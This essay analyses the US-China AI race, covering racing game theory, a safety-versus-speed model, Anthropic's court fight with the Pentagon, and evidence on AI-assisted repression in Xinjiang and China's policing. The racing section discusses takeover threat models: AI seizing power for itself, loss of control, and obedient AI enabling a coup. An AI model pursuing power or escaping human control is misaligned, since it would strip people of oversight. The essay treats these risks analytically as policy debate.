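Sacks has interests of his own. Transformer lists him as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, some of which compete with Anthropic. Model Republic connects a group linked to him with other Urban Legend campaigns. The plan's safety tests could work even if the plan is regulatory capture, and China could be dangerous whatever Amodei's motives are.

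Companies also cannot control what a government does once it accepts that AI is a matter of national security. In 2026 the White House barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, from using the company's latest models. Anthropic withdrew the models from consumers altogether. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* calls this ironic, because the company had long asked Washington to treat AI as a national security matter.

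### What Americans tell pollsters

Two polls suggest that most Americans do not put speed ahead of caution, though they presumably would if the campaigns had persuaded them. In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants stricter oversight of AI, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose caution. But the question described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone afraid of China could easily have chosen it.

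Gallup asked a more neutral question in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States stay ahead in technology. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The two polls' sponsors lean in different directions and got similar answers, which makes the preference for rules more believable. Neither question mentioned that China might take the lead as a result, and some people might have answered differently if it had.

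Another Gallup poll, which WNYC reported in June 2026, found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their own communities. This is weak evidence of how they weigh the competition with China, because people can object to a data center's noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills and still want their country to have the best AI.

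## The view that AI tyranny could come from any government, and that racing makes it likelier

Some critics deny that an American lead in AI would keep Americans safe from tyranny, though they accept that AI could make tyranny easy to impose and permanent, and even that superintelligence could give one country power over all the others. The obedient soldiers and police that Aschenbrenner fears would work as well for a president, a general or the head of an AI company as for the leader of the Chinese Communist Party.

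### Power inside the winning country

In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program to build AGI similar to the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want to race: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, and governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is likely to lead to war, to a loss of control over the AI, or to the end of liberal democracy in the country that wins.

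The last of these dangers most resembles what Americans fear from the Party. If an AI system could defeat the armies of other great powers, the few people who controlled it would have a similar advantage over everyone else in their own country. They might be the managers of one company, the head of the project or a group of security officials. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but an AI system would refuse only if its makers had trained it to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman want AI to work this way, but they think a race leaves no time for the research and public debate this would require. A government in a race would also keep the project secret, so voters and most legislators would have little say in who could give the system orders.

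An American government would also find some of this easier than the Party would. In the argument about Chinese rule, the Party first has to gain power over people in the United States. Washington already has police, prisons and tax records there, and it doesn't have to defeat a nuclear arsenal to use them. The obstacles it faces are the law and officials' willingness to follow it.

Amodei also worries that democracies could abuse AI, and he wants safeguards at home to prevent that. He disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether a country can build such safeguards while it is racing.

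### Dangers on the way to victory

Katzke and Futerman think a country that saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage would have reason to attack first, perhaps by hacking or bombing data centers. They see three ways to avoid this, and reject them all:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
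- The United States might hide its progress. But China could watch its energy use, construction and supply chains.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. The United States loses its lead if China can steal the American system, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* presents the risk of war as less certain. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI improving very quickly.

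Rapid improvement also makes AI harder to control. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Winning therefore matters most if AI improves rapidly, which is also when researchers would have the least time to learn how to control it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five possible catastrophes: AI that takes power for itself, people who use obedient AI to dominate others, a war to stop a rival, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines until people can't take them back. They argue that the five rest on different assumptions, so someone who finds one far-fetched still has to consider the others.

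Party rule over Americans would require all five steps to happen, whereas here one catastrophe is enough. If each of the five catastrophes had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 22.6 percent. But some of that danger would exist without a race. If racing raised each chance from 4 percent to 5, the total would rise from about 18.5 percent to 22.6, so racing would add only about 4 percentage points. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

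### Whether holding back could pay

Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the first set to describe the view they oppose.

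| What the governments do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the trust dilemma's payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a government would do better by racing even if it trusted the other to hold back. So the disagreement is largely about how good it would be to win alone. People who expect superintelligence to strengthen American democracy will value winning alone highly, while those who expect a coup or an uncontrollable system will not.

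Katzke and Futerman admit that racing can still be rational. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that thinks only of its own security will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

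That would require each side to check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be feasible, because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That distinction is hard to accept now that companies working toward superintelligence sell their models to ordinary businesses. *Triple Risk* adds that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make cheating easier.

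### A model of safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition could affect safety. Ding cites this model against Anthropic. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60 percent chance of working as intended and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

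A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity* toward that rival. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing one just below 0.2. With enmity 1, a rival's victory is worth nothing to the follower, so it will take a roughly 20 percent chance of success over losing. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, where the follower could not win even without any precautions. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

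With enmity 0.5, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to about 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth just as much to the follower, because it offers a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting its precautions, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

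| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Anyone who says that a Chinese victory would permanently end freedom is in effect claiming that enmity should be close to 1. In the model, that belief makes a disaster more likely even if it is correct. *Triple Risk* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which would put enmity above 1 because it treats a rival's victory as worse than destruction. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1.

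The model gives both teams the same enmity, but in the two-team example the follower's enmity forces the leader to cut its precautions. So while the United States is ahead, the danger depends mainly on how much China's leaders fear an American victory. Katzke and Futerman think Americans have given China's leaders good reason to fear one. They cite Amodei's hope that democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. This is an example of a *security dilemma*, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which arms in turn. If China were ahead, American fear of the Party would force China to cut its precautions in the same way.

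More competitors usually increase the danger, and so does more information. With two teams whose capabilities are between 0 and 1 and whose enmity is at its highest, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both know both capabilities. With five teams and no information, it is 80 percent. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, and monitoring is mostly useful for enforcing them, so the result on information is weaker evidence than it seems against Katzke and Futerman's proposal that governments monitor each other. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

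The percentages are not forecasts of a race between the United States and China. In practice, precautions do not always slow a company down, since customers also want reliable models, and competitors can bargain and change course. Still, the model makes it plausible that fear of a rival leads to haste, which would also weaken safeguards against a coup if they took time to build.

### The dispute over surveillance of Americans

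In 2026 a disagreement about how the US government itself may use AI went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

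The company argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could study only a small part of such data, but AI could use it to compile a file on every citizen. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

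Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Officials also objected to a company having a veto over the armed forces, and they have a point, since Anthropic is not elected.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a possible source of sabotage, which would shut it out of defense work. He also threatened to use a wartime production law to force the company to provide its models without the restrictions. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

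Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. A day after the Pentagon finalized the label, a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

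A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In an April order, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges attributed the label to Anthropic's refusal to allow those two uses. On September 25 they upheld the label two to one. The court found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains.

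On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases.

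This shows that a company's contract is a weak safeguard, though it is not evidence that the Pentagon has used AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. An administration that wanted mass surveillance could buy its AI from one of them, unless Congress or the courts prevented it.

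### Whether the Party might restrain AI sooner

Another argument draws on remarks by Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The Party cares above all about staying in power and distrusts any force it does not control, so it should see a superintelligent system as a potential rival. It already has branches inside many private companies, and it could put officials in AI laboratories to watch for signs of disobedience and order a shutdown. An American president might hesitate to interfere with a private company until the public demanded it.

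The argument is plausible about the Party's motives, but officials might not act on them. People in an authoritarian system often hide problems from their superiors. When the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about a new virus in Wuhan at the end of 2019, the police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. An engineer who noticed a dangerous AI system in a Chinese laboratory could report it to the Party but would take a serious risk by telling the public. The Party might also accept more danger if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

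Even if Shih's reasoning is correct, it applies only to AI that nobody controls, so it is no reason to worry less about AI that obeys the Party. A government that is very good at keeping its AI obedient would also be better at using it for surveillance and repression. People who mainly fear runaway AI could therefore see some advantage in a Chinese lead, but the same ability to control AI should alarm people who mainly fear tyranny.

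### What still limits American leaders

Defenders of an American lead reply that the two governments are not equally dangerous. American voters can remove their leaders. The Constitution limits a president to two elected terms, while China's legislature abolished the country's presidential term limit in 2018. Americans can also learn from a free press what their government is doing and challenge it in court.

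The Anthropic case supports both this reply and the critics' argument. The administration tried to punish a company for criticizing it, and a judge blocked the punishment within about a month. The Clearinghouse's records show that 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of the competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. By contrast, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped his company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, and he disappeared from view for about three months.

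But American courts are most cautious about national security, which is where a superintelligence project would most need their oversight. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the Pentagon's label during the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. A secret weapons project would probably get at least as much deference, and outsiders would have less evidence to bring to court. Elections and lawsuits also work only if officials obey the results. These checks are a good reason to trust the United States more than China with today's AI, but they will be a weaker reason once machines can replace those officials.

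### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The other reply, from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, is that a country far ahead has time to be careful. The race model supports this. When enmity is at its highest, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70 percent to 40 percent.

The time may also be more useful late in the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though they oppose racing, argue that safety researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones, and that powerful systems can help with the research. If so, six months of testing shortly before superintelligence could achieve more than six months today.

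A larger lead helps less if the way a country gains it frightens its rival. In the model, a lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.75. If chip controls doubled both the lead and China's enmity, the safety level would still be 0.75. The leading country also has to use the time its lead gives it to improve safety. *Triple Risk* argues that the Trump administration is unlikely to do this, since the administration's declared aim is "global AI dominance". The paper also warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator at home, because a president could use the time to secure personal power.

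Even if the United States leads China, competition between American companies may leave no single company time for a long pause to test its models. Suppose the companies are 12 months ahead of China but only one month apart. A company that stops for three months of testing would fall behind its American competitors, although the country would still be ahead of China. The waiting period that Amodei has proposed for all frontier laboratories would address this.

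## Whether AI makes repression cheaper and longer lasting: the evidence from China

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI and people who oppose racing against China mostly share the assumption that AI lets a few people watch and coerce many. China is the best place to test this assumption. Its police have been buying AI for more than a decade, and in the northwestern region of Xinjiang they have used computer surveillance on a whole population.

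### How the Xinjiang platform worked

According to credible estimates, by 2019 the authorities were holding up to a million of Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. They used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a computer system supplied by a state-owned military contractor, to help choose whom to investigate and detain.

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The group obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to send information to the platform and receive instructions. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they learned what the app required officials to do, but much less about how the central system made decisions.

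Cameras and checkpoints recorded where people and cars went, and devices called wifi sniffers picked up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also drew on records of electricity use, gas station visits and package deliveries. During home visits or on the street, officials typed in much of the rest, including a person's height to the centimeter, blood type, bank account, religious status and relatives' phone numbers. The platform linked everything to the person's national identity card.

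Much of the platform appeared to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the platform prompted an officer to investigate. Other triggers were using someone else's phone, using more electricity than normal, leaving one's registered area without police permission and staying abroad "too long". The app also directed officers to people whose relatives had foreign links, and it listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Most of these triggers had no clear connection to terrorism, which the authorities said they were fighting.

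Officials had to follow up each flag. An officer received a "mission" on the app, questioned the person or their family, sometimes searched a phone, filled in a form and noted whether the case needed further investigation. Other officials went through lists of flagged people and decided whom to detain. This work took a large staff. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government offices and state companies to visit and watch families. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red.

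So the platform still relied on human enforcers, but it directed and monitored them. The app recorded officers' locations and scored their performance, and the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, write that police had orders to follow the platform without question, although early versions wrongly labeled some people high risk. An officer who wanted to spare a neighbor would have had to enter a false report in a system that superiors could check. Officials have often limited repression by quietly doing less than they were told, and software can make that harder long before robots can replace them.

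### Whether police AI reduces protest

Researchers cannot tell from Xinjiang how much of the control came from technology, because the camps, checkpoints and home visits also expanded within the same few years. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing 344 Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province.

The four economists measured unrest using a database of events extracted from news reports, in which they found 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. To measure police purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition AI.

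Police bought more AI after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures vary), police there signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so police were probably responding to it rather than preparing for it.

Something else might still have driven both the unrest and the purchases, such as rapid growth that brought grievances and tax revenue. The economists therefore used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city can affect whether people there protest too, but it has no obvious influence on how much facial recognition the local police buy months later. When the economists counted only the unrest that such weather predicted, the effect on purchases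 was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It is harder to measure whether the AI works. Police buy most of it where there is most unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The economists asked instead whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police already owned more AI. It did:

- One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter.
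- A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half.
- Cameras without AI made no difference.
- AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference either, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from richer or better-run local governments.

A year after buying AI, police departments also hired fewer people, and more of the new staff worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the most direct evidence that AI reduces the labor needed for repression.

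The companies benefited as well. In the two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with high unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, or 49 percent more. Some were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression at home may therefore have helped China keep up in at least one branch of AI.

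The effect on unrest is much less certain than the effect on purchases. The estimate of a quarter has a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. The weather is random, but the police choose how much AI to buy, so prefectures with a lot of it may differ in ways the economists did not account for. News reports from a censored country also miss some unrest, although the counts were similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. The economists do not claim that AI is "(yet)" the main reason for China's political stability. Their data cover only about seven years, which is too short to show whether AI would keep a dictatorship in power for generations, as the lock-in argument requires.

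### What language models have added

Facial recognition identifies people, but someone still has to interpret the results, and Chinese agencies now want language models to do part of that work. Ryan and colleagues traced this change through purchasing documents, job advertisements and official announcements, mostly from 2023 to 2025. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, funded their report.

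| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | DeepSeek's R1 helps Hangzhou's "City Brain" process data from across the city | Officers go out and make arrests |
| Prosecution | A Shanghai system reviews evidence and recommends sentences | Prosecutors make the decision |
| Trials | A Shenzhen system drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases | Judges confirm the key information and decide |
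| Prisons | A prison in Guangzhou uses face scans to flag prisoners who look angry | Psychologists step in |
| Online censorship | Models find and delete banned material within seconds | Reviewers judge satire, coded language and new topics |

The Shanghai system also checks prosecutors' decisions. If a prosecutor prefers probation when the system recommends prison, or wants to drop a case when it recommends prosecution, the prosecutor has to explain the choice and submit a form for approval. Defendants had little chance of acquittal even without AI, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

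AI seems to save time. Anhui province says its system cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 percent. But the system handles theft, injuries and traffic offenses, so most of the time saved doesn't aid political repression unless police and prosecutors use it to pursue more dissidents.

Censorship is the part of repression closest to being automated, but companies were still hiring censors in 2025. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements, most of which offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Employers asked for "political acumen" because what people may say changes with the news, and a model trained on earlier bans may miss new ones. Censors also correct the models' mistakes, which helps to automate their own jobs. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and companies may already need fewer censors.

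Language models could also extend surveillance to people whose languages censors have had trouble reading. Commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because few customers use those languages. The government therefore funds a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models for these languages, partly to monitor public opinion. This is likely to increase surveillance rather than reduce staff.

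Some of these systems probably do less than officials say. Local governments want to look modern, and their suppliers want more contracts, so both have reason to exaggerate. Ryan and colleagues accept that some of the capabilities may be only "marketing and propaganda". Several police bureaus announced they were using DeepSeek only weeks after R1's release, when they had hardly had time to change how they worked.

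### Informants and Party organization

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on people and on the Party's ability to organize them. He thinks those who focus on cameras and algorithms overlook this most important factor. He based his account on yearbooks that local governments publish about their own work, including police work.

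In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he estimated that between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as general informants, mostly without pay. The police recruit other informants. China has only about 2 million uniformed police, but the Party has branches in workplaces, universities and neighborhoods. It also influences who gets jobs and other opportunities, so it can ask for favors that people find hard to refuse.

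Two large watchlists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, less than 1 percent of China's population. They include repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups and former soldiers. Around politically sensitive dates, local officials may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists this way would take at least 36 million people, so officials can do it only for a few targets. Pei thinks the system could collapse under the load if another 1 percent of the population began protesting.

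Better AI could raise that limit. Following another million people on foot means hiring more watchers, but a model that reads one million people's messages can read another million's almost as easily. Pei also says the present system watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. A model that read everyone's messages might find some of the unknown ones.

Minxin Pei doubts that technology saves money. He points out in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) that facial recognition cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and that local governments, which pay about 85 percent of the domestic security budget, are short of cash. China's spending on domestic security grew twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR (2024), but this is weak evidence of AI's effect because the whole economy also grew enormously and police used little AI for most of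 that period. Pei's doubts are compatible with the finding that police departments hire fewer people after buying AI, since they may spend as much on equipment as they save on wages. Nobody has published a good estimate of the total cost per person watched.

Pei's sources may lead him to underrate technology. Yearbooks mention informants and meetings, but the details of police software are secret, and he admits that outsiders know little about how high-tech surveillance works. He told Cheung that a mask or a hat can defeat facial recognition. But he has also written that the potency of the high-tech network was "on full display" in November 2022, when people across China protested against Covid lockdowns. According to Ryan and colleagues, the authorities tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to the police, and warned them at home. The authorities needed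 both technology to find these people and local officials to visit them.

### The social credit score that does not exist

In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan for a "social credit system". The result is a collection of company records, blacklists and local experiments, much of which concerns whether businesses pay their taxes, honor contracts and follow safety rules. Many Americans believe that the government gives every citizen a single score, which rises with good behavior and falls with bad, but it does not.

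The popular picture of a social credit score combines several real systems. Some cities gave residents points. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident at 1,000, added points for good deeds and subtracted them for offenses. Jack Ma's Ant Group offered a commercial score that could, for instance, spare users a deposit on a rented bicycle. Courts keep a national blacklist of people who have disobeyed judgments against them, usually by not paying a debt. People on it cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets.

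The blacklist can still hurt critics. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist, found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had put him on the list after he lost a defamation case. But such a ban requires only a court order and a shared database, not an AI assessment of his character. Pei expects more from grid management, in which the authorities divide a city into areas of about 1,000 people. They pay an attendant to patrol each area and report problems by phone.

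### Why AI might mislead a dictatorship

Rulers who punish criticism have trouble finding out what people think, and AI does not necessarily solve this. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that frightened citizens hide their opinions, which leaves fewer examples of real dissent in the data a government uses to train its AI. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, he found that AI censored less accurately after more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people say what they really think. Adding more data did not easily fix the problem, although data from freer countries helped.

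Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace described a related danger in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs. A government builds its assumptions into an AI system, acts on the results, and then treats the data from those actions as proof that it was right. Journalists, voters or opposition parties may point out the mistake in a democracy, but the people who notice it in a dictatorship may be afraid to say so.

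Bad predictions may hurt citizens more than rulers. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of 10 million plan to join a protest. A model that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 9,900 future protesters and about 100,000 people who had no plans to protest. A government that cared about the innocent could not detain people just because the model flagged them. In Xinjiang, where official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", the authorities seem to have worried little about such mistakes.

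Missing a real threat is more dangerous for the Party. The protests of November 2022 surprised the leadership, even though it had one of the largest surveillance systems in the world, and the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. The system was much better at finding protesters afterward than at predicting that they would protest.

This weakness may shrink, because people can't hide their movements, purchases and phone calls as easily as their opinions. Language models are also trained on text from many countries, including free ones. R1's reasoning often contains facts that its answers leave out, so the security services might be able to use a version whose answers include those facts. They would still need officials willing to pass bad news upward.

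### The security minister's warning

China's leaders see AI as a danger to their rule. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks. The first was that the technology was "directly threatening our political security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen wrote that hostile forces could use AI to invent political rumors and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking capabilities were growing quickly, but he did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

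Сизов (2026) reports in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* that the article appeared in China Cyberspace, the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen also warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolize standards. This closely resembles American warnings about China.

Chen's ministry runs the secret police, which gains money and authority when the leadership feels threatened, so the article is weak evidence that AI will undermine the Party but better evidence of how the Party will respond. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reports that Chen wants tighter Party control of AI. The government still plans to spread AI through the economy, research and its own offices, according to Cowhig's *2026* (2026), which also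 notes that more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by the middle of the year. The Party may therefore gain much more data about its citizens, while those citizens find it easier to produce material it does not want others to read.

### What the Party would lack in the United States

The Chinese evidence supports part of the argument that AI could replace human enforcers. Software has taken over some of the watching, sorting and paperwork, and it makes it harder for officials to ignore orders, but people still carry out the coercion. The police in Jiujiang, a city in central China, have more than 560 drones, which they use for surveillance and investigations, while human officers make the arrests. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Party found other officers who would. Even with today's police software, it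 would still need some soldiers.

Even the work AI does well depends on powers the Party has only at home. In Xinjiang, officials could enter people's houses, search their phones without a warrant, stop them at checkpoints and send them to camps. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* says that China's 2016 cybersecurity law makes it easier for the state to obtain data from internet companies. Chinese police have none of these powers over people in the United States. Pei told Cheung that China has much less coercive capacity and leverage over people abroad, and no comparable organization there. He also said that foreign governments can buy Chinese equipment but will not get the same degree of control from it, because "they cannot import the CCP".

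The Party can still buy or steal data about Americans, and AI could help it most in analyzing that data. Finding every supporter of Uyghur groups in millions of stolen emails would once have taken a large team of analysts who read English, but a language model could do much of the work. But to punish a nurse in Denver whose name came up, the Party would still need leverage over her.

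## Whether the Chinese state already watches and coerces people in the United States

The Party already has leverage over some people in the United States, mostly because they have relatives in China. Prosecutors, security agencies and AI companies have also documented Chinese operations against American politicians, phone companies and utilities. These operations are good evidence of how far the party-state can reach and what it is willing to do, but weaker evidence about the effects of a Chinese lead in AI, because most used no AI or American AI.

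### Exiles and activists

The case prosecutors have proved most fully involved no known use of AI. In May 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Lu Jianwang, a 64-year-old US citizen, of acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. According to the Justice Department's *Bronx Man Convicted of Operating Police Station for the Chinese Government*, Lu and another man, Chen Jinping, set up an office in Manhattan's Chinatown in 2022 on the orders of an official at the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. A banner inside read "Fuzhou Police Overseas Service Station, New York, USA". The ministry also gave Lu tasks such as locating a pro-democracy advocate who had moved to the United States. Chen pleaded guilty in December 2024.

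The jury also convicted Lu of obstructing justice by deleting messages but acquitted him of conspiracy, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His lawyer says Lu was helping people with paperwork during the pandemic. In Documented's *Community Leader Convicted in Case Tied to Alleged Chinese “Overseas Police Station”*, the lawyer accuses the government of "dressing up a paperwork case". Beijing called the charges fabricated, according to TVB News' *New York man convicted of operating Chinese spy outpost* (2026).

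Prosecutors agree that Lu helped Chinese citizens renew their driver's licenses. But Newsday (2026) reported from the trial that the ministry had announced 30 such stations around the world, and someone who does favors for immigrants is well placed to ask them where a critic lives. The verdict establishes whom Lu worked for, but it is not evidence that anyone harmed the advocate the ministry wanted him to find.

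Other prosecutions have followed. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced two men's sentences in *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026). On December 1 a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport, according to the department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* (2026) reports that she is accused of repeatedly visiting the United States to collect intelligence while claiming to work for a think tank.

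Chinese dissidents and supporters of Taiwan, Tibet and the Uyghurs accuse Beijing of using agents to spy on and harass them in the United States, according to IANS's *Chinese diaspora, activists in US face growing transnational repression* (2026). A count that combined intelligence collection with the intimidation of exiles would overstate the repression, and a count of convictions would miss people who never report a threat because they fear for their families.

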